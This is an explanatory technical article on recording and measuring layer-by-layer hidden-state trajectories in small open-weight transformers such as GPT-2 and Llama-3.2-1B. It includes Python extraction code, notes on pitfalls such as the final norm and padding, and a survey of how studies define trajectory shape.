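# Layer-by-layer hidden-state trajectories in small open-weight transformers

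## What is a hidden state, and how does a layer change it?

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It turns each piece of the text into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which changes them. After the last layer, the model converts one of the vectors into a probability for each possible next word. A hidden state is the vector for one piece of text after a given layer. It is called "hidden" because it is inside the computation, between the input text and the prediction.

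Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, run it, and save every hidden state. In layer order, the hidden states for one piece of text form a series of points in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models* (Sarfati, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats the layer number as a kind of time and the vector as a moving point, and fits an equation to its movement. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (Pandey, Singh and Mahdid, 2026) takes a similar picture from neuroscience, where researchers plot the joint activity of many neurons as a path. It measures how long the hidden-state paths are and how sharply they turn.

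Whether "path" is a good word for a sequence of hidden states depends on what each layer does to the vector. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) is small enough that we can follow these changes step by step.

### Tokens and embeddings

The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers and uses vectors of 768 numbers. Its model card on Hugging Face lists 124 million parameters, though some papers, including one by Pandey and colleagues, list 117 million. Hugging Face hosts open-weight models and maintains a widely used software library for running them.

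A program called a tokenizer first cuts a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token its number in a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries. In the example on Hugging Face's *GPT-2* page, the prompt "Hello world" becomes two tokens, "Hello" (15496) and " world" (995). The space before "world" is part of the token. Adding a space before "Hello" changes its number to 18435, which gives the model a different starting vector. The tokenizer for OPT, a family of models from Meta, also puts an extra marker at the front of every prompt, according to Hugging Face's *OPT* page, so "Hello world" produces three vectors.

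The model then replaces each number with a vector from a table that has one row of 768 numbers for every vocabulary entry. Row 15496 is the embedding of "Hello". GPT-2 has a second table with one row for each of 1,024 positions, and it adds the first row to the embedding of "Hello" and the second to the embedding of " world". The model learned the values in both tables during training. The two sums are the starting hidden states, written $h_0$. From here to the last layer, the model represents the prompt as a grid of 2 by 768 numbers.

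The model needs the position vectors because attention, the next operation, ignores word order by itself. *Large Language Models* (2025) explains that in Qwen2.5, a model family from Alibaba, without position information, shuffling the earlier tokens would not change the attention result for the current token.

### Attention and the feed-forward step

A layer consists of two steps. The first, attention, is the only point at which information passes from one token to another. For every token the model multiplies the hidden state by trained matrices and gets three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update token $i$, it takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of each token $j$ up to and including $i$, divides by the square root of the vectors' length $d$, and turns the results into positive weights that sum to one. The output is the weighted average of the values:

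$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weights for " world" are 0.7 on "Hello" and 0.3 on " world" itself. The output for " world" is then 0.7 times the value vector of "Hello" plus 0.3 times the value vector of " world". GPT-2 does this in 12 parallel attention heads, each with its own matrices and vectors of 64 numbers. It joins the 12 outputs end to end, which gives 768 numbers again, and multiplies them by one more matrix.

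The sums stop at $i$ because GPT-2 masks all later tokens. " world" can attend to "Hello", but "Hello" can attend only to itself, so its attention weight on itself is 1 in every head. At any given layer, the hidden state of "Hello" is therefore the same in every text that begins with that token.

The second step, the feed-forward step, works on each token separately, although the vector for " world" already contains whatever attention brought over from "Hello". In GPT-2, this step multiplies the vector's 768 numbers by a matrix that expands them to 3,072, applies a curved function to each one, and uses a second matrix to bring the list back to 768. Without the curved function, the two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix.

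Before each step, GPT-2 normalizes a copy of the vector. Layer normalization, or LayerNorm, subtracts the average of the 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and then scales and shifts each number by trained amounts. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. *TinyLlama* (2024), the report on a 1.1-billion-parameter model, gives the usual reason for normalizing before each step instead of after it, which is that training is more stable.

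### The update equation

The model adds the output of each step to the vector that it already has. For a GPT-2 layer this gives

$$m = h_l + \mathrm{Attn}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l)), \qquad h_{l+1} = m + \mathrm{FF}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(m))$$

and, with $f_l$ standing for everything that the layer adds,

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + f_l(h_l)$$

Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. A network could instead have each layer write a new vector from scratch. The fifth and sixth vectors might then use their coordinates in unrelated ways, and the difference between them would mean little. With addition, $h_{l+1} - h_l$ is exactly what the layer contributed, and the contributions add up:

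$$h_{12} = h_0 + f_0(h_0) + f_1(h_1) + \dots + f_{11}(h_{11})$$

The vector starts at the embedding and makes 12 displacements in one and the same space, which is why "path" comes so naturally.

The equation doesn't limit the size of $f_l$, so one layer can move the vector a long way. The vector takes no positions between one point and the next except the midpoint $m$ after attention. Sarfati and colleagues drew continuous curves through the points for mathematical convenience, but they warned that the in-between positions have no interpretive value.

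Some models have no midpoint between attention and the feed-forward step, because they compute both from the same $h_l$ and add both results at once. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) used this design at all model sizes because it was becoming common in the largest models, despite general advice against it below 6 billion parameters. Their small models still performed about as well as OPT models of the same size. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023) describes the same parallel layout for Microsoft's Phi-1, and Phi-1.5 has the same architecture.

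The short form of the equation also hides something. Because of attention, $f_l$ depends on the other tokens as well, and for token $i$ the full version is

$$h_{l+1}^{(i)} = h_l^{(i)} + f_l\big(h_l^{(1)}, \dots, h_l^{(i)}\big)$$

In the prompts "Hello world" and "The world", " world" is token 995 in second position, so it starts from the same $h_0$. The first layer then adds something different in each case because the earlier token is different, and the two paths separate. So even the exact position of one token's vector is not enough to work out where it goes next. For this reason, Sarfati and colleagues put a random term in their equation, even though the real computation always gives the same path for the same prompt.

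### From the last vector to the next word

After layer 12, the model applies one more normalization, the final norm, and multiplies the result by the embedding table. In GPT-2 this is the same table that turned tokens into vectors at the start. Each of the 50,257 vocabulary entries gets a score, the dot product between the normalized vector and that entry's row. The model then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total to get probabilities. Pythia uses a separate output table because Biderman and colleagues had seen earlier work suggesting that this makes a model easier to interpret.

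LayerNorm divides out the size of a vector, so doubling every number in $h_{12}$ would leave the scores practically unchanged. The prediction depends only on the proportions among the numbers, but the length of a path also depends on their size. Sarfati and colleagues leave the final norm out of their paths.

The model predicts the next token from only the last token's vector, here that of " world". The vectors of earlier tokens influence the prediction only through attention. To generate longer text, the model samples a token from the predicted probabilities, appends it to the prompt and runs again. This sampling makes the output vary. On the model card, five runs from "Hello, I'm a language model," give five different continuations, including "a language for thinking, a language for expressing thoughts."

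Running the whole prompt again for each new token would waste work, since later tokens cannot change the hidden states of earlier ones. The software therefore caches the keys and values of all earlier tokens at every layer. GPT-2 stores 768 key numbers and 768 value numbers per token at each of its 12 layers, or 18,432 numbers per token in total. The model then processes only the new token, compares its query with the stored keys, and returns hidden states for that token alone. Many newer models shrink the cache by letting several query heads share one key and one value. Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, has 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads, according to its configuration file on Hugging Face.

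### The small models that researchers use

Researchers often study hidden states in the same few small models. Hugging Face trained one of them, DistilGPT2, to imitate GPT-2 using half as many layers.

| Model | Layers | Vector width | Position scheme | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (smallest) | 12 | 768 | learned | LayerNorm |
| DistilGPT2 | 6 | 768 | learned | LayerNorm |
| OPT-125M | 12 | 768 | learned | LayerNorm |
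| Pythia-160M | 12 | 768 | rotary | LayerNorm |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24 | 896 | rotary | RMSNorm |
| TinyLlama | 22 | 2,048 | rotary | RMSNorm |
| Phi-1.5 | 24 | 2,048 | rotary | LayerNorm |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 2,048 | rotary | RMSNorm |

The layer counts match those in the developers' papers, the survey *Small Language Models* (2024) and, for Qwen2.5-0.5B, the model card on Hugging Face.

The position scheme, listed in the position column, affects where a path begins. "Learned" means the scheme described above. GPT-2 adds a trained position vector to the embedding, so the same token starts from a different point at each place in the text. Rotary models leave the embedding unchanged and rotate the queries and keys inside attention. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) explains that the result depends on the distance between two tokens, not on their absolute positions. Llama-3.2-1B is rotary, so a given token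 always has the same $h_0$, and position affects the path only from the first layer on. Pythia follows GPT-NeoX-20B in rotating only a quarter of the dimensions.

The main practical reason for choosing these models is their small size. GPT-2 produces 13 vectors of 768 numbers for each token, so the hidden states for its longest input, 1,024 tokens, take up about 41 megabytes at four bytes a number. A text of the same length in Llama-3.2-1B takes about 143 megabytes. Pandey and colleagues extracted the states of 150 short prompts from GPT-2, TinyLlama and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 in under four hours on a single consumer graphics card, and the files took up less than 12 gigabytes. They excluded models above 70 billion parameters to keep full control on their own hardware. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes a 175-billion-parameter model with 96 layers and vectors of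 12,288 numbers. Its hidden states would take up about 120 times as much space per token as GPT-2's, and its parameters alone would fill some 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. Small models can even be trained on modest hardware. *On the information rate of phones, syllables and words* (2026) reports training a six-layer relative of OPT-125M on one graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory.

The other reason is access. Zhang and colleagues released OPT because outsiders could use most of the few large models available at the time only through an online interface, which didn't let them see the parameters. Biderman and colleagues went further and published 154 checkpoints, or copies saved at different points in training, for every Pythia model. One was saved before training began, so researchers can compare a trained network with the same network before training.

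All eight models are far weaker than the leading models of 2026. In *Textbooks Are All You Need II*, Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) tested the largest GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters. It solved none of the programming problems in HumanEval, a standard test, and fewer than 3 percent of a set of grade-school math problems. Their own Phi-1.5 solved 34 percent of the programming problems and 40 percent of the math problems. According to figures from Meta that NVIDIA reproduces, Llama-3.2-1B answered 32.2 percent of the questions correctly on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25 percent. NVIDIA's *Model Information* page lists 49.3 percent on the same exam for the version that Meta trained to follow instructions, but only 27.2 percent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions on which guessing also gives 25 percent.

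Sarfati and colleagues worked mainly with a 24-layer GPT-2. They accept that the model is unsophisticated but argue that, because it writes coherent text in response to a prompt, it already contains the essence of a modern language model. That is a reasonable working assumption for the basic mechanics, since the newer models in the table keep the same additive update. It is much less secure for reasoning, which GPT-2 can hardly do. The group extended its analysis to Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 billion parameters and to two small Llama 3.2 models, all still far less capable than frontier models. Outside researchers cannot repeat the analysis on the strongest closed models because the developers do not release the weights.

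## How are hidden states recorded at every layer during inference?

Inference means running a trained model without changing its parameters. In an ordinary run, GPT-2 computes every hidden state but needs each one only until the next layer has used it, and the program returns only the word scores. To study the trajectory, researchers have to make the program keep the hidden states. Most either set Hugging Face's Transformers library to return them or attach a hook, a function that copies a layer's output as the model computes it.

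Both methods take a few lines of Python. Knowing exactly which vectors they return is harder, because the last one is usually not the output of the last layer.

### Asking the library for every state

The code below loads the smallest GPT-2, runs it once on "Hello world" and asks for all hidden states.

```python
import torch
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM, AutoTokenizer

name = "openai-community/gpt2"
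tok = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(name)
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(name, dtype=torch.float32)

enc = tok("Hello world", return_tensors="pt")
with torch.no_grad():
    out = model(**enc, output_hidden_states=True)

len(out.hidden_states)         # 13
out.hidden_states[0].shape     # [1, 2, 768]
```

The `no_grad` line stops PyTorch, the framework underneath the library, from storing the extra information needed for training. The result is a tuple of 13 arrays, each with three dimensions: the number of texts in the batch (1), the number of tokens (2) and the width of the vectors (768).

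There are 13 arrays rather than 12 because, as Hugging Face's *Model outputs* explains, the tuple holds the embedding output plus one entry per layer. Entry 0 is therefore $h_0$, with the position vector already added in GPT-2 and OPT. Llama-3.2-1B likewise has 17 entries. In the forum thread *Embeddings from llama2*, a user got 33 entries of width 4,096 from a Llama 2 model with 32 layers. The same user explained that the library's "pipeline" function generally returns a Llama model's word scores instead of its hidden states.

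The numbering makes off-by-one errors easy. Python counts from zero, so GPT-2's twelve layers are `h[0]` to `h[11]` in the code, and the output of `h[5]` is entry 6. A result that a paper reports "at layer 6" may come from entry 6 or from the output of `h[6]`, which is entry 7.

To get the path of a single token, we stack the entries and pick a position:

```python
path = torch.stack(out.hidden_states)[:, 0, -1]    # [13, 768], for " world"
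```

### Copying the states with a hook

PyTorch lets users register a function on any part of a network. Each time that part finishes its computation, PyTorch calls the function and hands it the input and the output. Nothing about this is specific to language models. *Intermediate Activations*, a tutorial hosted by Stanford, teaches it on ResNet18, a network for recognizing images, as an alternative to rebuilding or modifying the network. This code copies the output of all 12 GPT-2 layers:

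```python
states = {}

def keep(index):
    def hook(module, inputs, output):
        h = output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output
        states[index] = h.detach().cpu().clone()
    return hook

handles = [layer.register_forward_hook(keep(k + 1))
           for k, layer in enumerate(model.transformer.h)]
with torch.no_grad():
    out = model(**enc, output_hidden_states=True)
for handle in handles:
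    handle.remove()
```

The `isinstance` check is needed because a layer may return either a bare array or a tuple whose first element is the hidden state, depending on the model and the library version. Older code often takes `output[0]` without checking, which silently keeps only the first text in the batch if the layer returns a bare array.

A hook used for recording must not return anything, because PyTorch replaces the layer's output with whatever a hook returns. *Model hooks*, part of the fast.ai library's documentation, lists changing a layer's input or output as one use of hooks, and researchers do this to test what a hidden state does. The hooks should be removed after recording, because any left in place will keep running and overwrite the saved states the next time anyone uses the model.

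Hooks need more code than the flag, but they can record states the flag doesn't return, such as the midpoint $m$ between attention and the feed-forward step. They can also save memory by moving each vector off the graphics card as soon as it is computed and by skipping layers the study doesn't need. Several tools provide ready-made hooks. For example, the Kempner Institute's *kempnerforge.model.hooks* module takes a list of layer names, records their outputs during a run, keeps them in ordinary memory and can write them to a file.

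TransformerLens is another common tool in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. It reimplements many open-weight models in a uniform layout, with named hook points at every stage of every layer.

```python
from transformer_lens import HookedTransformer

tl = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained_no_processing("gpt2")
logits, cache = tl.run_with_cache("Hello world", prepend_bos=False)
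cache["resid_post", 11]        # output of the last layer
```

Here `resid_post` is the residual stream after a layer, and `resid_mid` is the residual stream at the layer's midpoint. The two options in the code avoid defaults that can make TransformerLens measurements disagree with those from the Transformers library on the same model and prompt. The standard loading function, `from_pretrained`, rewrites GPT-2's weights so that the 768 numbers in every hidden state average zero. The predicted probabilities stay the same, because LayerNorm subtracts the average anyway, but the hidden states are different vectors and their paths have different lengths. TransformerLens also puts a start marker in front of every prompt, so "Hello world" would give three vectors instead of two.

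The nnsight library leaves the original model as it is and lets the user refer to any internal value inside a `with` block:

```python
from nnsight import LanguageModel

lm = LanguageModel("openai-community/gpt2")
with lm.trace("Hello world"):
    h12 = lm.transformer.ln_f.input.save()
```

`ln_f` is the name of GPT-2's final norm in the code, and its input is the output of the last layer.

The Transformers library now uses hooks to implement the flag. According to Hugging Face's *Tracing model intermediate outputs*, each model's code used to collect its own hidden states as it went through the layers. Now a shared piece of code called `capture_outputs` attaches hooks to the layers, collects the outputs they capture and adds them to the result. Each model's code specifies which class of component to hook. Recording can now fail if a researcher replaces the model's layers with a custom version,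 because the hooks still target the original class and never run. The library updates the specified class automatically for models loaded with `from_pretrained`, provided the replacement is registered, but not for models that a researcher constructs directly.

### Before or after the final norm?

Entry 12 could hold either $h_{12}$ or $h_{12}$ after the final norm. A user of version 3.1.0 of the library asked which it was for GPT-2 in the forum thread *Last layer hidden state*. Hugging Face warns that the last entry does not always match `last_hidden_state`, because some models process that output further, so one has to check each model's code.

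For GPT-2, the last entry in the hidden-state tuple, entry 12, is the output of the 12 layers after the final norm, `ln_f`. It is the same vector as `last_hidden_state`. Older versions of the library saved the input of each layer, $h_0$ to $h_{11}$, and then added the normalized vector at the end. The newer hook-based code captures the raw output of the last layer, $h_{12}$, but then replaces it with `last_hidden_state`, so the tuple is the same as before and neither version returns the raw $h_{12}$.

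OPT-125M works the same way, with a norm called `final_layer_norm`, but the family has exceptions. The serving library vLLM has code that skips this norm for some models fine-tuned with versions of Transformers before 4.20.1. OPT-350M has no final norm, and its embeddings are narrower than its hidden states, as Hugging Face's OPT page indicates. It shrinks the vector from 1,024 numbers to 512 after the last layer, and the last entry holds the shrunken version, so the difference between the last two entries is undefined.

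For Llama-3.2-1B, the last entry also comes after the final norm, which the code calls `norm`.

| Model | Layers in the code | Final norm in the code | Entries | Last entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | `model.transformer.h` | `model.transformer.ln_f` | 13 | after the norm |
| OPT-125M | `model.model.decoder.layers` | `model.model.decoder.final_layer_norm` | 13 | after the norm |
| Llama-3.2-1B | `model.model.layers` | `model.model.norm` | 17 | after the norm |

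Saving the last vector after the final norm can greatly distort the last layer's apparent step. Suppose that the vector before the last layer is (1, 2, 6) and that the last layer adds (1, 0, 2), which gives (2, 2, 8). LayerNorm subtracts the average, 4, and divides by the standard deviation, about 2.83. If its trained scale is 1 and its shift is 0, the saved vector is roughly (−0.7, −0.7, 1.4). Subtracting the second-to-last saved vector from this one gives (−1.7, −2.7, −4.6), which is two and a half times as long as the real step and points almost the opposite way, about 150 degrees from it. Some published measurements show a strikingly large last step, and the final norm is an obvious possible cause.

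The norm cannot be undone afterwards, because it discards the vector's original size, and LayerNorm discards the average as well. The hook on the last layer solves the problem. In the code above, `states[12]` is the raw $h_{12}$, and the corrected path is:

```python
raw = list(out.hidden_states[:-1]) + [states[12]]
path = torch.stack(raw)[:, 0, -1]
```

For OPT and Llama, only the name of the list of layers changes. A researcher who has only the standard output can instead drop the last entry and study the path up to $h_{11}$. This loses one step but keeps the other points comparable.

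### One forward pass or generate()

The code so far processes a given text once, in what is called a forward pass. Many researchers want the hidden states of text that the model writes itself. The library's `generate()` function writes text by running one forward pass after another, and it returns hidden states if we set two options. In *The hidden_states when i use model.generate*, a forum user working with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model needed both options.

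```python
gen = model.generate(**enc, max_new_tokens=3, do_sample=False,
                     return_dict_in_generate=True,
                     output_hidden_states=True)

len(gen.hidden_states)           # 3, one per forward pass
gen.hidden_states[0][12].shape   # [1, 2, 768]
gen.hidden_states[1][12].shape   # [1, 1, 768]
```

`generate()` returns hidden states with an extra level, where the outer index is the forward pass and the inner one is the entry, from 0 to 12. `hidden_states[-1]` is therefore the last forward pass, with all its layers. One answer in the forum thread mistakes it for the last layer's states for all new tokens and tries to join it to the states of the prompt.

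The sizes differ because of the cache described in the previous section. If A, B and C stand for the three tokens that the model writes after "Hello world", the three passes look like this:

| Pass | Tokens processed | Positions returned | Token chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | "Hello", " world" | 2 | A |
| 1 | A | 1 | B |
| 2 | B | 1 | C |

The model never processes the last token it generates, so that token has no hidden states. With the cache off, every pass would return the hidden states of all earlier positions again. A 50-token prompt with 100 generated tokens would then produce 9,950 vectors per layer instead of 149.

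The table also shows that "the hidden state of the generated token" can mean two different vectors. For token A, one is the final vector for " world" in pass 0, from which the model chose A. The other is the vector the model computes for A itself in pass 1, one position later, which starts from A's embedding and is used to choose B. In a reply to *I analyzed hidden-state dynamics across 7 open-weight LLMs*, a forum post about an independent project, a commenter compared such a pair at the final layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B and found that their directions were only moderately similar. Studying how the model chooses a word requires the first vector, while studying how it represents a word already in the text requires the second.

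It is often simplest to generate the text first and then run one ordinary forward pass over all of it:

```python
with torch.no_grad():
    full = model(gen.sequences, output_hidden_states=True)
```

This returns all five positions, including C, in the same format as for any other text. The model generated the token at position $i$ from the state at position $i-1$. Later tokens cannot affect the states at earlier positions, so the vectors match those from `generate()` except for rounding. The code passes token IDs rather than text because decoding and re-encoding the output can produce different tokens.

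The forum user's code also set `num_beams=4`, which makes the model generate four candidate continuations in parallel and drop weak ones. Some of the returned states therefore belong to text that never appears in the answer. The separate forward pass avoids this problem too.

### Padding and start markers

To process several texts at once, the program adds padding tokens to the shorter ones so that all are the same length. Hugging Face recommends padding GPT-2's inputs on the right because of its position vectors. If three padding tokens come before "Hello", a plain forward pass adds the fourth position vector to it instead of the first, so its hidden-state trajectory starts from a different point. Padding on the right does not change the real tokens' hidden states, because they cannot attend to anything after them.

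Right-padding has its own trap. The last position of a short text now belongs to a padding token, and `[:, -1]` picks out a meaningless vector. The attention mask, a list of ones for real tokens and zeros for padding, gives the correct position:

```python
last = enc["attention_mask"].sum(dim=1) - 1
```

An average over all positions must also exclude padding. During generation, padding goes on the left because new tokens are added at the end of the text, and `generate()` computes the position IDs from the attention mask. For a few hundred short prompts, it is safer to run them one at a time.

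Start markers also affect the trajectory. Llama-3.2-1B's tokenizer, like OPT's, adds one to every text. Prompts for models trained to follow instructions also need a chat template, a fixed set of markers around the user's message. The Llama template already contains the start marker, so a program that applies the template and then tokenizes the result in the usual way can end up with two. Each extra token shifts the positions of the tokens after it and is another token they can attend to.

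### Numerical precision

The code above sets `dtype=torch.float32` because version 5 of the Transformers library loads a model in its published format by default, and Meta published Llama-3.2-1B in bfloat16. A 32-bit number holds about seven significant digits. Researchers often use 16-bit formats to halve the memory. The float16 format holds about three digits and cannot represent numbers above 65,504. The bfloat16 format covers about the same range as 32-bit numbers but is less precise than float16.

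Small errors matter for trajectories because a step is the difference between two vectors that can be much larger than the step. Between 2,048 and 4,096, bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 16. If one coordinate of a hidden state is 3,008 and a layer adds 5, the sum rounds back to 3,008 and the layer's contribution is lost. In float16 the spacing in this range is 2, so the sum would round to 3,012 or 3,014. Hidden states sometimes contain a few very large values, so the example is plausible.

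When the model runs in 16 bits, each layer works with a rounded vector, so errors can build up from layer to layer. Running it in 32 bits and rounding the hidden states only when saving them gives each saved state one small error. Quantized models, which store the weights in as few as 4 bits, are a bigger change, and their trajectories are those of a slightly different model.

Dropout also affects the recorded paths. During training, it randomly sets a tenth of GPT-2's values to zero at several points, and while it is on, the same prompt gives a different path every time. Models loaded with `from_pretrained` have dropout off. But researchers often build an untrained model from its configuration as a baseline, and that model starts with dropout on. Calling `model.eval()` turns it off. Otherwise, the untrained model's paths would look more erratic than they are.

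### How much space the states take

A model with $L$ layers and vectors of width $d$ produces, for a text of $T$ tokens at $b$ bytes per number,

$$(L+1) \times T \times d \times b \ \text{bytes.}$$

Storing the hidden states from every layer for 50 tokens as 32-bit numbers takes 13 × 50 × 768 × 4 = 1,996,800 bytes for GPT-2, or about 2.0 MB. Llama-3.2-1B takes 17 × 50 × 2,048 × 4 = 6,963,200 bytes, or about 7.0 MB.

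| What is saved, in 32-bit numbers | GPT-2 | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| One token, all entries | 40 KB | 139 KB |
| One text of 50 tokens | 2.0 MB | 7.0 MB |
| 1,000 texts of 50 tokens | 2.0 GB | 7.0 GB |
| Only the last token of 1,000 texts | 40 MB | 139 MB |

Many trajectory studies use only the last token's hidden states, so a thousand trajectories take up less space than a short video. Saving the raw $h_{12}$ from the hook as well adds 3 KB per token in GPT-2. Saving the state at the midpoint of every layer nearly doubles the total.

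While the model runs, the word scores can take up more memory than the hidden states. GPT-2 computes 50,257 scores for each token, which comes to about 10 MB for 50 tokens. Loading the model with `AutoModel` instead of `AutoModelForCausalLM` avoids this because `AutoModel` stops after the final norm. The next check needs the scores, though, so it makes sense to run it first.

### Checking the saved states

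If the saved states are right, the last one must reproduce the model's own word scores. For GPT-2, we can test three versions:

```python
norm, head = model.transformer.ln_f, model.lm_head
with torch.no_grad():
    a = head(out.hidden_states[-1])          # last entry as it is
    b = head(norm(states[12]))               # hook, then final norm
    c = head(norm(out.hidden_states[-1]))    # norm applied twice

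for scores in (a, b, c):
    print((scores - out.logits).abs().max().item())
```

The first two differences should be zero or tiny compared with the scores, and the third should be large. This pattern shows that the last entry was recorded after the final norm and the hook's vector before it. If `a` were wrong and `c` right, the last entry would come from before the norm. The same test works for OPT-125M and Llama-3.2-1B with the names from the table above, and it is worth repeating after every library update.

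The test should use the model's own norm. The user who started the thread *Outputs.hidden_states[0][-1] always returns the same logit regardless of the question* tried and failed to rebuild the model's output from its saved states with a handwritten norm. The code computes one average over the entire array, which mixes all the tokens in a prompt, whereas a real LayerNorm treats each token separately. It also leaves out the trained shift and normalizes every saved state, including the last. Any of these errors is enough to give wrong scores, though the user may have had other problems.

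Rebuilding the scores checks only the final hidden state. To check the intermediate states, we can compare `states[1]` through `states[11]` with the same entries in `out.hidden_states`. They should be identical because both methods copy the same vectors. A mismatch usually means that the hook is on the wrong layer or the numbering is off by one. With TransformerLens, comparing probabilities is better than comparing scores because its standard loading function also shifts all the scores for a token by the same amount.

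### What a study has to report

"We recorded the hidden states at every layer" leaves most of these choices open. In the forum thread about seven models, the commenter advised the author to spell out exactly which states the project had extracted, and much of the list below follows that reply. For others to repeat the measurement, a study should state:

- the exact model, including the revision of the downloaded files and whether it is the base or the instruction-following version
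- the software and its version, and for TransformerLens whether it rewrote the weights
- the exact input as the model received it, with any start marker, chat template and padding, and preferably the token numbers themselves
- whether the states come from one forward pass or from `generate()`, with or without the cache, and the sampling settings if the model wrote the text
- which tokens the study used, and for generated text whether it used the state that chose a token or the state of the token itself
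- how it combined several tokens, if it did, for example by averaging them
- where in the layer it took the vector: after the whole layer, after attention, or from the output of one of the two steps before the model adds it to the residual stream
- whether entry 0 is the embedding, and how the layer numbers in the text correspond to the entries
- whether the last vector comes before or after the final norm
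- the number format during the run and in the saved files, and whether dropout was off
- the result of a check that the saved states reproduce the model's word scores.

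## What is a trajectory across depth, and how is its shape measured?

A trajectory across depth is the ordered list of hidden states that a model computes for one input, from the embedding to the last layer:

$$\tau = (h_0, h_1, \dots, h_L)$$

Drawing a path through hundreds of dimensions discards most of its information, so researchers describe its shape with a few numbers, such as its length and how sharply it turns. Two studies can report different numbers for the same model and prompt because they tracked different vectors or used the same name for different formulas.

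### Which vectors make up the path

A prompt of ten tokens has ten hidden states at every layer, and the definition above doesn't settle which of them $h_l$ stands for.

Many researchers choose the last token, because the model predicts the next word from that token's vector alone. Sarfati and colleagues call it the "pilot" token and follow it in texts of 50 tokens. Their path through a 24-layer GPT-2 has 24 points, one after each layer, and leaves out the embedding. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, also follow the last token, but they record it twice in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, before attention and before the feed-forward step. The 32 layers give 64 points, starting with the embedding and ending midway through layer 32, one feed-forward step before the final hidden state.

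Pandey and colleagues average the hidden states of all $n$ tokens in the prompt:

$$h_l = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_l^{(i)}$$

They averaged the token paths because they wanted one path per prompt that didn't depend on quirks of position and that worked for prompts of any length. For prompts about a single word, such as "bank", they used that word's last token instead. An average path can look unlike the individual token paths. If a layer moves one token by (2, 0) and another by (−2, 0), the average doesn't move, although each token moved a distance of 2. The average path can never be longer than the average length of the individual paths, and it is usually shorter. A single token with very large values can also dominate the average.

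Other researchers treat each token separately. Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, give each token its own path and score. Shibata, Yano and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining*, measure how much each layer changes each token, then average the changes. The order matters because measuring first gives an average step of 2 for the two tokens moving in opposite directions, while averaging first gives 0.

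*Truth as a Trajectory* (Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues, 2026) joins the paths of all tokens into one long sequence, with the first token's steps through every layer followed by the second token's, and so on. A 50-token text in GPT-2 would give 600 steps. Between one token's steps and the next token's, the sequence jumps from the last layer back to the first, so a turning angle there would compare two steps that don't follow each other. To tell correct answers from incorrect ones, the researchers first tried simple measures such as step length. These measures did worse on the last token alone, the average over tokens or the answer's tokens alone than on the long sequence, so the choice of path affected the result, at least for this task.

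Quemy (2026), in *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear*, builds one path for each word in the vocabulary instead of one for each text. If $P(v)$ is the set of places in a large body of text where the next token is $v$, and $s_l^{(t)}$ is the hidden state at place $t$, the path of $v$ is

$$h_l^{v} = \frac{1}{|P(v)|}\sum_{t \in P(v)} s_l^{(t)}$$

Quemy gives the example of "dog" in "he walked the dog" and "she fed her dog". The path of "dog" averages the hidden states of "the" and "her", because the model has to predict "dog" from those tokens. The path therefore starts at the average embedding of "the" and "her" and never passes through the embedding of "dog". Quemy ran 25,000 Wikipedia articles, cut to 128 tokens each, through Pythia-160M and obtained 25,268 such paths.

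Quemy averages over each token's occurrences because individual paths depend on their context and are practically unique, which makes them hard to study statistically. The averages are noisy for rare tokens. Quemy measured this noise by splitting each token's occurrences into two random halves and comparing the two averages at the final layer. The noise was 40 percent of the typical distance between different tokens for a token that occurred five times, and 2 percent for tokens with more than a thousand occurrences. The model never computes these average vectors, and Quemy found that their steps follow a simple linear rule much more closely than the steps of individual tokens do.

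### Movement across layers and movement across words

Researchers also use "trajectory" for a path that stays at one layer and moves from token to token. In a grid of a text's hidden states, with one column per token and one row per layer, a path across depth runs down a column and a path across tokens runs along a row. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, follow rows in Google's Gemma 2 27B. They measure how sharply the path turns from token to token and call it "straightened" when it turns less at a later layer than at the first. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, follow the tokens a model generates while working on a problem, recording hidden states at every tenth token in five layers.

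A step down a column is the vector that a layer added to the residual stream, but a step along a row isn't an update of this kind, because the model doesn't compute the vector for " world" by adding something to the vector for "Hello".

He, Homan and Hinzen (2026), in *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics*, measure paths across words and across layers in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the same stories. For the path across words, they use the last layer and rescale the coordinates so that each has the same spread over a story. For the path across layers, they use the hidden states without rescaling and leave out the embedding. The turn at a word in the path across words depends on the next word, but a word's path across layers doesn't, because later tokens can't affect earlier ones.

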